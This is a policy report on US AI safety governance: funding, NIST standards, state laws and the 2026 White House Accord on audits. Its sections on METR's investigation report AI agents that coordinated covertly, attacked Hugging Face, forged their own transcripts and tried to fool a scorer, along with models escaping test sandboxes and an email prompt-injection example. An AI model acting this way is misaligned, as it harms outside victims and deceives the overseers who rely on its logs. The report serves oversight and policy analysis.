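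Developers also give grants. In December 2023 OpenAI, with support from the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, offered $10 million for research on controlling AI systems smarter than people. Five months later it disbanded the internal team behind the programme. A developer knows its own models best and can give researchers access to them, but it has little reason to pay for a study that might delay its next release.

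| Funder and programme | Amount | Dates | Who chooses the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $20 million planned, including $5 million from Open Philanthropy | Calls in 2023 and 2024; some grants run into 2027 | The NSF and its partners set the theme, and scientists propose projects |
| DARPA, AI Cyber Challenge | About $29.5 million in prizes | 2023 to 2025 | DARPA |
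| UK AISI, Alignment Project | About £27 million by February 2026 | Since July 2025 | UK AISI publishes a list of problems, and scientists propose projects |
| Coefficient Giving, call for technical safety research | About $40 million | Early 2025 | The foundation lists 21 areas, and applicants choose among them |
| OpenAI, grants for controlling advanced AI | $10 million | December 2023 to February 2024 | OpenAI sets the theme, and applicants propose projects |

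None of these sums is large by the NSF's standards. The $10 million a year for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems equalled about 1% of the agency's planned AI spending in 2025, so the NSF could afford another such programme even under a reduced budget.

### The grant review in Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409 sets only one task about grants, and it is much narrower than a safety research programme. Section 2(e) gave the White House budget office until 2 July to determine whether any federal grant programme had "available and relevant funding" for applicants developing advanced AI tools that detect software flaws. The office had to coordinate with the National Cyber Director and CISA.

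The budget office could meet this duty by concluding that no such money existed. It did not have to publish its answer or move any funds, and it does not seem to have announced a result. Congress often limits a grant programme to particular purposes, so a company that builds security software might not be able to get money meant for rural hospitals' equipment, for example.

The review also concerns using AI to protect other software, and a grant for that would not help anyone learn whether the AI itself was safe. Several teams in DARPA's contest released their tools for anyone to use. If the budget office did find money, one sensible use would be adapting those tools for organisations that can't afford their own security staff.

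### Slow grants, fast models

A grant of three or four years outlasts several generations of frontier models. This matters most for research about a particular model, such as an estimate of how often it gives dangerous advice, which may be out of date before a journal publishes it. Shortening every grant to match the companies' release schedules would still be a mistake, because a way of measuring dangerous advice, or a proof about a whole class of systems, can stay useful much longer, and doctoral students need several years of steady support.

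The NSF can already fund urgent work more quickly through its RAPID grants, which provide up to $200,000 for a year and which staff can approve without outside review. When a wildfire threatened the Grand Canyon's water supply in 2025, the NSF used one to help researchers monitor the spring that feeds it. An AI incident could also justify a RAPID grant. After the attack on Hugging Face, for instance, one could have paid a university team to find out whether other companies' agents would behave the same way, if those companies granted access.

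The NSF is moving towards a mix of long and short grants. In August 2026 it announced 12 funding calls worth $1.5 billion, which allow up to five years of support where the science needs it and encourage short grants for testing new ideas (ExecutiveGov's *NSF Unveils $1.5B in Science & Engineering Funding*). The money depends on future appropriations, according to FedScoop's *NSF offers $1.5 billion in foundational research funding*. The calls cover many sciences, and neither account mentions AI safety as a theme.

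Several funders can also crowd into one subject and neglect another. The NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme excluded research on securing systems against attackers, presumably because the NSF had a separate cybersecurity programme. A jailbreak involves both safety and an attacker, so each programme could have rejected a proposal to study jailbreaks as belonging to the other. Coefficient Giving included jailbreaks in its list of areas, which shows how a private funder can fill a gap if it knows about it.

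Some duplication is worth paying for. If a developer funds a study that finds its model safe, someone else should fund a second team to repeat it. Funders waste money when two of them unknowingly support nearly the same project while nobody pays for an expensive, unglamorous one, such as another laboratory trial with novices.

In the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program, Open Philanthropy could see the proposals and the reviewers' comments, so it could have funded good projects that the NSF lacked the money for. The NSF now makes far fewer awards, so it will turn down more good proposals. Sharing proposals and reviews in this way would let other funders find some of them without the expense of another review.

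## Standards bodies: how guidance becomes a requirement

A technical standard is a document that explains how to make, measure or manage something in enough detail for different organisations to do it the same way. Paying researchers to invent a safety test doesn't get developers to run it, or to run it consistently, but a standard can help with both. A law or contract can make a voluntary standard compulsory, so NIST indirectly influences what companies must do.

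### Who writes standards

Private organisations write most American technical standards. For AI, the main ones are ISO and IEC, two international bodies with a joint committee on the subject, and IEEE, a professional association of engineers. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits US standards organisations and represents the United States at ISO. Volunteers, many of them company employees, draft a text in committee, vote on it and answer objections until most committee members can accept it.

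NIST does research, brings people together and publishes its own guidance. It invites comments on its drafts but makes the final decisions itself, so its guidance is not a consensus standard.

TIA, a telecommunications trade association, points out that the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 tells federal agencies to use technical standards that private consensus bodies write or adopt. An agency may decline to use a private standard that would be impractical or conflict with the law, but it has to explain why to the White House budget office. That office's guidance on the Act, *Circular A-119*, last revised in January 2016, also encourages agencies to take part in the private committees that write standards.

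An agency that gained the power to require safety tests would therefore start by looking for a consensus standard to adopt, but it would find very few for frontier models.

### The AI Risk Management Framework, from draft to law

In a January 2021 law, Congress directed NIST to write the AI Risk Management Framework, now NIST's best-known AI document, and specified that it should be voluntary. NIST developed the framework in public, with a request for information, a concept paper, two drafts and three workshops (NIST, *AI RMF Development*, 2021).

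The framework in NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023) has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Roughly, an organisation decides who is responsible for AI risks, works out whom a system could harm, tests it and acts on the results. Each function breaks down into more specific outcomes. One is that the organisation evaluates a system for safety and shows that the remaining risk does not exceed its "risk tolerance", which the organisation sets itself under another outcome. So two developers could both follow the framework carefully and reach opposite decisions about releasing the same model.

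In December 2023, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to control its use of AI. Unlike NIST's framework, it comes with a certificate that an outside firm can issue after auditing an organisation. Anthropic has had one since January 2025. The certificate covers how the company manages AI and is not evidence of what any particular model can do.

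A "crosswalk" shows which parts of one document correspond to parts of another, so that a company can use the same work for both. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists one between its framework and ISO/IEC 42001. Microsoft supplied this crosswalk, working from the final draft of the ISO standard, and NIST does not endorse it. For the safety outcome, the crosswalk points to ISO's provisions on risk assessment, testing, monitoring and event logs, none of which sets a pass mark.

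| Date | Step | Months since the previous step | Whom it bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | Congress orders the framework | – | NIST |
| July 2021 | NIST requests information | 7 | Nobody |
| December 2021 | Concept paper | 4.5 | Nobody |
| March 2022 | First draft | 3 | Nobody |
| August 2022 | Second draft | 5 | Nobody |
| January 2023 | Final framework | 5 | Nobody |
| December 2023 | ISO/IEC 42001 | 11 | Only companies that accept it by contract |
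| May 2024 | Colorado passes a law that refers to the framework | 5 | Nobody yet |
| July 2024 | NIST adds a profile for generative AI | 2 | Nobody |
| January 2026 | Texas's AI law takes effect | 17 | Nobody directly, but following the profile can help a company's defence |
| May 2026 | Colorado repeals its law before it takes effect | 4.5 | Nobody |

Colorado came closest to giving the framework legal force. Its 2024 law covered companies that use AI for important decisions about people, such as hiring. It would have required them to take "reasonable care", which they could have shown by running a risk programme consistent with NIST's framework, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). The state postponed the start from February 2026 to 30 June 2026, and Governor Jared Polis signed the repeal 47 days before the new date. The attorney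 general had already said he would not enforce the law that summer (Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*).

Colorado's replacement AI law focuses on disclosure and no longer requires risk programmes. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Nixon Peabody's *Colorado legislature passes bill to repeal and replace the Colorado AI Act* (2026) advised companies that had prepared for the old law to keep and adapt their programmes, partly because of requirements in Texas, California and Illinois.

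A Texas law bans certain intentional misuses of AI. A company that discovers its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. The profile is voluntary, but a company that follows no such framework gives up that defence. The law took effect in January 2026, almost three years after NIST finished the original framework.

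California's frontier AI law, in force since the same month, matters more for the most capable models. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they incorporate national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". A developer that commits to a NIST or ISO document in its framework and then ignores it risks a fine of up to $1 million, although the law itself does not make any such document compulsory.

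A customer can require a standard sooner than a legislature can, by writing it into a contract. When ISO/IEC 42001 came out, National Law Review's *ISO Publishes New International AI Standard* predicted that buyers and vendors would start writing it into their contracts.

The federal government has turned guidance into a requirement with NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53. Contractors must implement it under purchasing rules and the FedRAMP programme, according to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*. NIST first published the catalogue in February 2005, and it became compulsory for most federal systems about a year later. This happened because Congress had already required agencies to meet minimum security standards, but no comparable law supports the AI framework.

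Where a law does refer to NIST's work, changes at NIST can alter the law's effect. Texas's law, for example, refers to the most recent version of the profile. The July 2025 AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove mentions of misinformation, diversity and climate change from the main framework, and NIST has been revising it since. Those deletions would hardly affect tests for hacking or weapons, but a President could one day have NIST weaken a safety provision that a state relies on, without a vote in that state.

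### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

On 17 February 2026 CAISI launched a programme for AI agents, which carry out tasks without a person approving every step. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes three lines of work:

- NIST will hold meetings, identify gaps and write voluntary guidelines to help industry develop standards.
- NIST and the NSF will support open protocols, the shared rules by which agents from different makers can work together.
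- NIST will do research on agents' security and on how an agent proves its identity.

NIST's initiative on AI agent standards is largely about adoption. NIST hopes to prevent a market in which agents cannot work together and customers do not trust them. The initiative doesn't oblige anyone to do anything, so *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative*, an analysis published by Mondaq, was premature in calling the launch the moment when agent risk became a compliance obligation. The same analysis expected NIST to coordinate rather than mandate.

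The first steps toward guidance on AI agents were quick. In January, CAISI asked for information about securing agents, with a deadline of 9 March, and it planned to begin listening sessions in April. NIST took comments until 2 April on a concept paper about agents' identity and permissions, and received more than 600 responses. On 27 August, *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) opened a series of NIST blog posts on the subject. Two months later, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), which Booth published with colleagues from NIST and MITRE, set out ten principles.

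Under these principles, each agent has its own identity, which investigators can trace to whoever launched it. Its access is minimal, temporary and revocable, a person intervenes when the stakes are higher, and the agent cannot alter the record of what it did. One threat the principles address is the "confused deputy", a program that uses its legitimate access on behalf of someone who lacks that access. For example, a stranger's email might contain hidden instructions to forward a company's invoices, and the agent that reads the owner's mail might follow them. If a separate system decides what the agent may send and to whom, the instructions fail even when the model tries to carry them out.

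Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that existing standards and technology do not yet fully meet all ten principles. NIST still has to run demonstrations and write a practice guide.

The principles took just over eight months from the launch. In that time Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6, and Moonshot released Kimi K3. OpenAI's agents also attacked Hugging Face. The delay does limited damage here because giving an agent revocable access makes sense whichever model it runs on.

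Timing was a bigger problem for the older framework. NIST finished it eight weeks after ChatGPT appeared, and took almost another 18 months to finish a profile for generative AI.

### What a standard for frontier models would need

The American standard for bicycle helmets specifies how far to drop a helmet containing a dummy head and requires the head's deceleration to stay below 300 times the acceleration due to gravity. Any competent laboratory can run the test and get about the same answer. A comparable standard for frontier models would need an agreed test of dangerous ability, a threshold above which the ability is unacceptable without safeguards, and a way to measure whether the safeguards work.

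None of these exists in a form that developers and governments have agreed on. CAISI, UK AISI and the developers have many tests, but a score is hard to turn into a threshold. A model that correctly answers 80% of a set of questions about viruses may or may not help a novice in a laboratory, as the trial by Hong and colleagues showed.

Safeguards are harder still to measure, because people attack them deliberately. The share of malicious requests that a model refuses depends on which jailbreaks the testers try, and someone may later invent a better one. A standard could instead be based on how much time and skill a good team needs to get past the safeguards, though the result would depend on the team.

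In July 2024, NIST released the first draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1). It advised developers to predict what a model will be able to do before they build it, protect it from theft, test before release how people could misuse it, and watch for misuse afterwards. Abbate and Lekas, of a software industry association, praised the draft for being clear about difficulties such as the uncertain link between a measured ability and actual harm, and the immaturity of methods for evaluating safeguards.

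NIST drew on comments from more than 70 experts for the second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), and added an appendix on evaluation. It published the draft five days before President Trump took office, and comments closed on 15 March 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* lists no later step, and no final version seems to have appeared. The change of administration is the most likely reason, because officials soon dropped "safety" from the name of the unit that wrote the draft.

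NIST has continued to work on protecting AI systems. In August 2025 it proposed "control overlays", which adapt the SP 800-53 catalogue to five situations, from a company using a chatbot to a developer building a model. A draft on the security of AI data centres, SP 800-239, was open for comment until 25 September 2026. Another draft, which NIST (2026) released on 9 November, classifies attacks on AI systems, including agents, so that later standards can use the same vocabulary.

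These documents could become compulsory in fairly few steps, because contractors already have to follow the catalogue they build on. Following them would make a model harder to steal or hijack but would not determine whether it is too dangerous to release.

### Industry influence and slow committees

One common objection is that companies write the rules they will later have to follow. The agent initiative is designed to be "industry-led", and Microsoft wrote the crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42001. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and research institutions, reports that NIST adopted many of its recommendations on AI 800-1. Law firms present this access as an opportunity. Pillsbury, for example, told financial institutions that engaging early might let them shape agent standards before those standards affect procurement and supervision.

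Defenders of the system reply that companies know how their products fail, and that an unworkable standard protects no one. The budget office's circular also requires a consensus body to balance its participants' interests and hear appeals, and NIST takes comments from anyone. The AI Alliance's claim does not show that its recommendations weakened the draft.

But an open process favours organisations that can spare the time to take part. A large developer can send an employee to every meeting for two years, while a civil-society group with one AI specialist cannot. This problem is most serious when a committee chooses thresholds, because a developer's next release could depend on where they are set. The NSF or a private funder could improve the situation modestly by paying independent experts to attend.

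The other objection is that standards arrive too late. This is more of a problem for frontier testing, because Congress could make tests compulsory next year and still have no agreed test to require. Lateness is a poor explanation of what happened in Colorado, where NIST's framework was ready 16 months before the state passed its law, which legislators then delayed and repealed.

NIST can move faster when it doesn't need a committee's consent. Its May 2026 workshop on AI incidents had more than 400 participants, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. In October, about three months after the attack on Hugging Face, NIST, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for developers whose agents evade controls during training or testing. The practices include shutting down the behaviour, confirming containment before agents resume work and notifying the government,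 according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

Five months from workshop to guidance is quick enough to be useful, so NIST could sensibly publish a provisional test for frontier models, revise it after each round of use and leave ISO to agree a formal version later. A law or contract that refers to the test would need to allow for those revisions, which brings back the risk of political editing.

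### The Frontier Model Forum

Developers also write guidance together through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The forum publishes papers on subjects such as how to evaluate models for biological risks and what a developer's safety framework should contain. In March 2025 its member companies agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

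The Forum can work quickly because its members run the tests themselves and only a few companies have to agree. Their papers can give NIST or ISO a starting point, and a practice that several developers already use is easier to turn into a standard than one invented by a committee. But companies writing down their common practice are unlikely to demand much more than they already do, and smaller developers and outside critics have no vote.

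The Forum would not count as a consensus standards body under the budget office's circular, so federal agencies don't have to prefer its papers. California's reference to "industry-consensus best practices" is looser and probably covers them. A developer there could cite a Forum paper in its safety framework without needing a state official's approval, years before ISO had a standard on the subject.

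## Outside evaluators and auditors: the White House Accord

Without outside checks, a developer can publish a safety framework, cite the Frontier Model Forum's papers in it and then ignore it. On 29 September 2026, the leaders of six companies promised such checks when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Accord is about a page long, names no auditor and sets no penalty for a company that breaks its promise.

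### What six companies promised

The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, which mainly makes the chips that the others use. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft had agreed in May to let CAISI test its models, so it evidently accepts some outside testing, but it has not promised under the Accord to hire an auditor.

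The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the commitments in full. Each company will:

- monitor its models during training and use, in areas such as hacking and biological and chemical threats, and make sure that they don't break into other systems
- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls
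- appoint an independent committee of its board to receive everyone's reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

The auditor checks whether the controls "are operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. A developer that planned to review 1% of its agents' activity would pass if it reviewed 1%, even if that was far too little to catch an attack. Kumari's *US AI accord* pointed out that the Accord specifies no single testing method. The companies will instead meet regularly to agree on standards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warned that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

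On 3 December, members of the Super Intelligence Force met the companies and set dates. SpaceX attended on behalf of xAI, its subsidiary. The White House statement, as quoted by CNA (2026), is worded more firmly for some steps than for others.

| Date | Step | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | "agreed to" |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | agreed |
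| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | "committed to" |
| 31 January 2027 | Hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | "will aim to" |

The auditor is due in December, a month before the standards. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found a similar problem in OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, whose audits and other main requirements depended on earlier steps that the proposal did not spell out. The auditor could spend January helping to write the standards, but it would then have to judge its own advice.

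The board committees may make less difference than the others. OpenAI's board has had a safety and security committee since 2024, so one was already in place when the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and can replace directors who displease him. A committee can still help if the auditor reports to it directly, because managers then can't keep a bad result from it.

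The Biden administration set a recent precedent in 2023, when it persuaded leading AI companies to make voluntary safety commitments. After Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked 16 signatories whether they would keep their commitments, and only some explicitly said they would (*Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*, 2024). FedScoop cited an earlier review that found progress on testing and cybersecurity but more work to do on public reporting and on ways for outsiders to report problems. Companies had good commercial reasons to test and secure their models anyway, so the slower progress on reporting probably better shows what a voluntary commitment achieves by itself.

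### Who could do the audits

The Accord lets a company choose an auditor or an evaluator. The two usually do different jobs, and few organisations are good at both. An evaluator tests a model, for instance by giving it a simulated network to break into. An auditor checks whether the company does what it claims, such as whether anybody reads the alerts from its monitoring system and whether that person can stop a training run.

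| Kind of body | Main skill | Usual access | Who pays | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research organisations such as METR and Apollo Research | Testing agents and looking for deception | Models and records that the developer agrees to share | Donors, or the developer through fees or free computing | Often, after the developer has removed secrets |
| Specialist security firms | Investigating break-ins and testing defences | Internal systems, under contract | The developer | Usually only with the client's consent |
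| Accounting firms | Checking records and internal controls | Documents and staff, under contract | The developer | Often a short opinion, with the details kept private |
| University groups | Inventing tests | Mostly models that anyone can use or download | Research grants | Usually free to publish |

METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do. It doesn't take payment from a developer for an independent assessment, so a company that wants to "hire" it by 31 December would have to find another arrangement. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) describes Apollo Research as a safety tester for several AI companies. Apollo specialises in testing whether models deceive people. In 2025 it advised Anthropic against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic published that advice when it released the finished model, though no law required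 it to.

Security firms know more about containing an intruder. OpenAI brought in one, CrowdStrike, to validate key findings about the Hugging Face attack, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Accounting firms have the most experience checking whether a large company follows its own procedures, and enough staff to do it every year. But they would have to hire or borrow people who can tell whether a monitoring system would detect an agent hiding its work.

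University groups can publish most freely but have the least access. They are better placed to build the tests auditors use, as Carnegie Mellon researchers did with ExploitBench.

A sensible audit team would therefore combine an accounting or security firm with a research organisation. But six companies have only four weeks from the December meeting to find auditors, and only a handful of research organisations can do this work. Some companies will probably meet the deadline by extending a contract with a firm that already works for them, which is the quickest option but also the least independent.

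### METR's six days at OpenAI

The best public example of outsiders working inside a developer is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI and METR agreed on terms on 29 July, nine days after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, then worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. They had planned to stay for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, partly to fill gaps they had found in its data.

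OpenAI gave the team more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions, including their written reasoning. The team also talked to nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the data.

The agents had been working on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use a particular flaw to break into a program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, to prove that it got in. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but the agents noticed that they could leave each other messages in a shared software repository. About 1,200 agents joined this message board, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face.

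METR found that the agents already had the test's answers when they attacked Hugging Face, although news reports had commonly described the attack as an attempt to steal them. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate any flag. They attacked mainly to learn how to fool an automated scorer, which they believed would read their transcripts and fail anyone who hadn't used the intended flaw. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, and the agents could have passed just by submitting the flags.

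Securing the answers would not have stopped these agents, since they didn't need them. Removing impossible tasks might have helped more, because the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually been given a task that nobody could solve as instructed. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be broken into through the intended flaw.

METR also found that agents had faked parts of their own transcripts, making it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, showed clear signs of this. All the cases METR saw were small experiments, but a company that relies on transcripts to monitor its agents needs to know that the agents can alter them.

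OpenAI published its own report on the same day. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI's report omitted the prompt given to the agents. METR also omitted the prompt but reported that the instructions clearly told agents to use only the intended flaw. *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem* criticised OpenAI's report for quoting almost none of the models' reasoning. METR quoted enough to show agents recognising that the attack was outside their task and joining in anyway.

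### What METR could not check

OpenAI and METR limited the work to seven agreed questions, so the team could not assess whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, whether its planned repairs would work or how training had produced this behaviour. The Accord's auditors are supposed to assess whether safeguards are effective, so METR's work, though valuable, would not count as an audit of OpenAI's controls.

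The period under review ended on 13 July. Agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems until 19 July, but METR saw no transcripts from those later days. METR also couldn't run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident, including for its own researchers. METR therefore couldn't repeat the test with one condition changed, such as making the task solvable, to see whether the model would still attack.

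METR had to take OpenAI's word for some facts, including that nobody had edited the transcripts. To check how much its transcripts covered, METR picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. It concluded that the transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board.

Three people with six days each would have had to read about 72 transcripts a day, many of them millions of tokens long, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, even though about 5% of the attacking agents were copies of that model. GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes that the team didn't notice for some time. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR found no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied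 to protect the other agents, but was not confident that it would have noticed such lies.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30 passages, down from more than 100 in METR's private report. METR published a statement that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report says otherwise. More auditors should publish such statements, because readers can then learn whether the cuts affected the conclusions while the company still protects its secrets.

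METR also disclosed that its staff knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future. This affected some of their judgements about drafting and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. On the forum LessWrong, commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI had control over the text and over future access. This goes a bit far, given how much unflattering detail METR published, but the commenters were right that the team was too small and its questions too narrow.

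### When the evaluator makes the mistake

Outside testers can cause incidents as well as investigate them. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. An outside evaluation partner had apparently misconfigured some of those environments. METR also cited an incident report from UK AISI about unsanctioned behaviour by agents during cyber testing.

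These cases show that hiring an outside evaluator adds another place from which a model can escape, often one with fewer security staff than the developer has. Developers' own tests aren't necessarily safer, since OpenAI's agents escaped from an environment that OpenAI had built. Whoever approves auditors should also inspect their test environments. The contract should say who must shut down a test that goes wrong and who must tell the victim, because otherwise each party may assume the other will do it.

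### What would make the promises binding

The Accord says that turning its commitments into law may make sense over time. Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Until Congress acts, the FTC is the federal agency most likely to enforce it, through its power over deceptive practices.

To win a deception case, the FTC has to show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to them. It could easily show this if a company falsely announced that it had hired an independent auditor. Proving that a company's controls were not "robust", as the Accord promises, would be much harder, and saying that a board "will aim to" meet by 31 January is hardly a promise. The FTC also usually can't fine a company for a first deception. Instead, it gets an order telling the company what to do and seeks fines if the company breaks it.

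Facebook's history shows the uses and limits of such an order. A 2012 FTC order required the company to have an outside assessor review its privacy programme every two years. Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC, which found the privacy controls effective for the two years to February 2017, even though Facebook had learned during that period that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on its users. In 2019 the FTC imposed a $5 billion penalty and a stricter order with two safeguards that the Accord's audits lack: the FTC can approve or remove the assessor, and the assessor must gather its own evidence rather than rely mainly on what managers say.

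An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI developers. The inquiry could give the FTC documents that show whether a company's safety claims are true. It might also end in an order requiring a company to hire an auditor, though the inquiry itself doesn't require this.

There are reasons to doubt that the FTC will be strict. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, according to Crowell & Moring, so he would have to bring a case over commitments that his own task force is helping companies carry out. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) also called for a review of the FTC's earlier investigations and orders, to remove any that "unduly burden AI innovation".

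States have moved faster than Congress. Illinois will require safety audits of frontier developers from 2028. A company that has spent 2027 working with an auditor under the Accord should find this easy, but one that let the commitment lapse will have to start again. It is less clear who will decide whether an auditor is qualified to do the Illinois audits. California has focused on the auditors, with laws signed in October 2026 that create a registry of AI auditors and a process for validating them. The registry would help customers choose a good auditor, as well as find one, if the state tested firms' skill and required them to declare financial ties before listing them.

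A few days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, a bipartisan group of six House members proposed mandatory audits by auditors that the Commerce Department would accredit, according to *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*, from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Their bill appears to be the Frontier Act. That bill, as described in *Congress moves at tech pace*, would also create a public register of frontier developers and have the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, report every year on whether the auditors are still independent of the companies. That report would cost little and would be worth having under any of these schemes.

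Another idea is a self-regulatory organisation, a private body funded by an industry that makes rules for its members. The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which inspects and fines American stockbrokers. It works largely because the law requires most brokers to join and the Securities and Exchange Commission must approve its rules. In 2025 the policy analyst Dean Ball, who later helped write the AI Action Plan, proposed a variant in which government would license private bodies to set safety standards and check compliance. Developers that signed up would get some protection from lawsuits over other people's misuse of their models.

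The meetings the Accord's signatories have promised to hold could grow into such an organisation. Unless a law backed it, a company could leave as soon as it disliked a rule. Congress could also protect the organisation from antitrust claims, a protection the companies' informal meetings can't count on.

| Source of the duty | Who decides whether an auditor is qualified | Position in early December 2026 |
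|---|---|---|
| The Accord | Each company, for itself | Voluntary; auditors due by 31 December |
| An FTC order against a company | The FTC, if the order says so | None over the Accord so far |
| Illinois's audit law | Unclear | Applies from 2028 |
| California's auditor laws | The state | Signed in October 2026 |
| The Frontier Act | The Commerce Department | A bill that lapses in early January unless Congress passes it |
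| A self-regulatory organisation | The organisation, perhaps under an agency's supervision | Proposed |

### Hiring outsiders or building a public investigator

The argument for outside bodies is mainly practical. METR published its report four weeks after agreeing on terms with OpenAI, while a new federal office would need a law, an appropriation and staff before it could start. Private organisations can also pay specialists more than civil service rules allow, and they don't lose their director when the White House changes its mind, as CAISI did in April. Developers may talk more openly to a research group than to an agency that could share what it learns with prosecutors.

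However, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported METR's own view that a full investigation, including of how training produced the behaviour, could take weeks or months. A developer that accepts outside investigators for six days may not accept them for two months, particularly if they want to question the people training its next model.

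One argument against relying on outsiders is that the audited company controls them. The company chooses the auditor, sets the questions, supplies the evidence and can decline to renew the contract. METR took no fees but still needed OpenAI's permission for everything else. Another argument is that the auditor owes its duty to its client. If it found that a developer's agents could escape and attack a hospital, the Accord would not require it to tell CISA or the hospital.

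Two writers quoted by Common Dreams, Arnold and Llerena, want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony after a serious AI incident and bring in experts such as METR. Their model is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. In July a coalition of AI policy and research leaders had also asked the Trump administration to investigate the Hugging Face attack with help from independent auditors (MacKenzie, in *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident*). This division of work makes sense because the government can demand evidence and outside experts know how to interpret it. The federal body would investigate incidents after they happen, so companies would still need regular audits.

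The six companies could fix some of the weaknesses in the contracts they sign this month. An auditor with a fixed term of several years would have less reason to please its client. The contract could let the auditor publish a summary, with a statement about redactions like METR's, and require it to warn a named federal agency about any immediate danger to the public. A company could also agree to have its auditor judge both whether the controls are good enough and whether they operate "as intended". The Accord neither requires nor prohibits these terms.

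## One list shared among many agencies: the plans of 2023 to 2026

A president who wants AI models tested, secured and studied has to divide the work among dozens of agencies. The White House tried this four times between October 2023 and October 2026, with an executive order, a national security memorandum, an action plan and a task force. Agencies reported finishing much of the work in the executive order on time, but outside reviewers found some of it poor. President Trump has since cancelled the order and the memorandum.

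### Four ways to share out the work

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, was the longest of the four. Researchers at Stanford University split it into 150 requirements, and the Congressional Research Service found that it gave tasks to more than 50 federal bodies. Almost all the tasks with deadlines were due within a year. A White House AI Council, chaired by a deputy chief of staff, coordinated the agencies.

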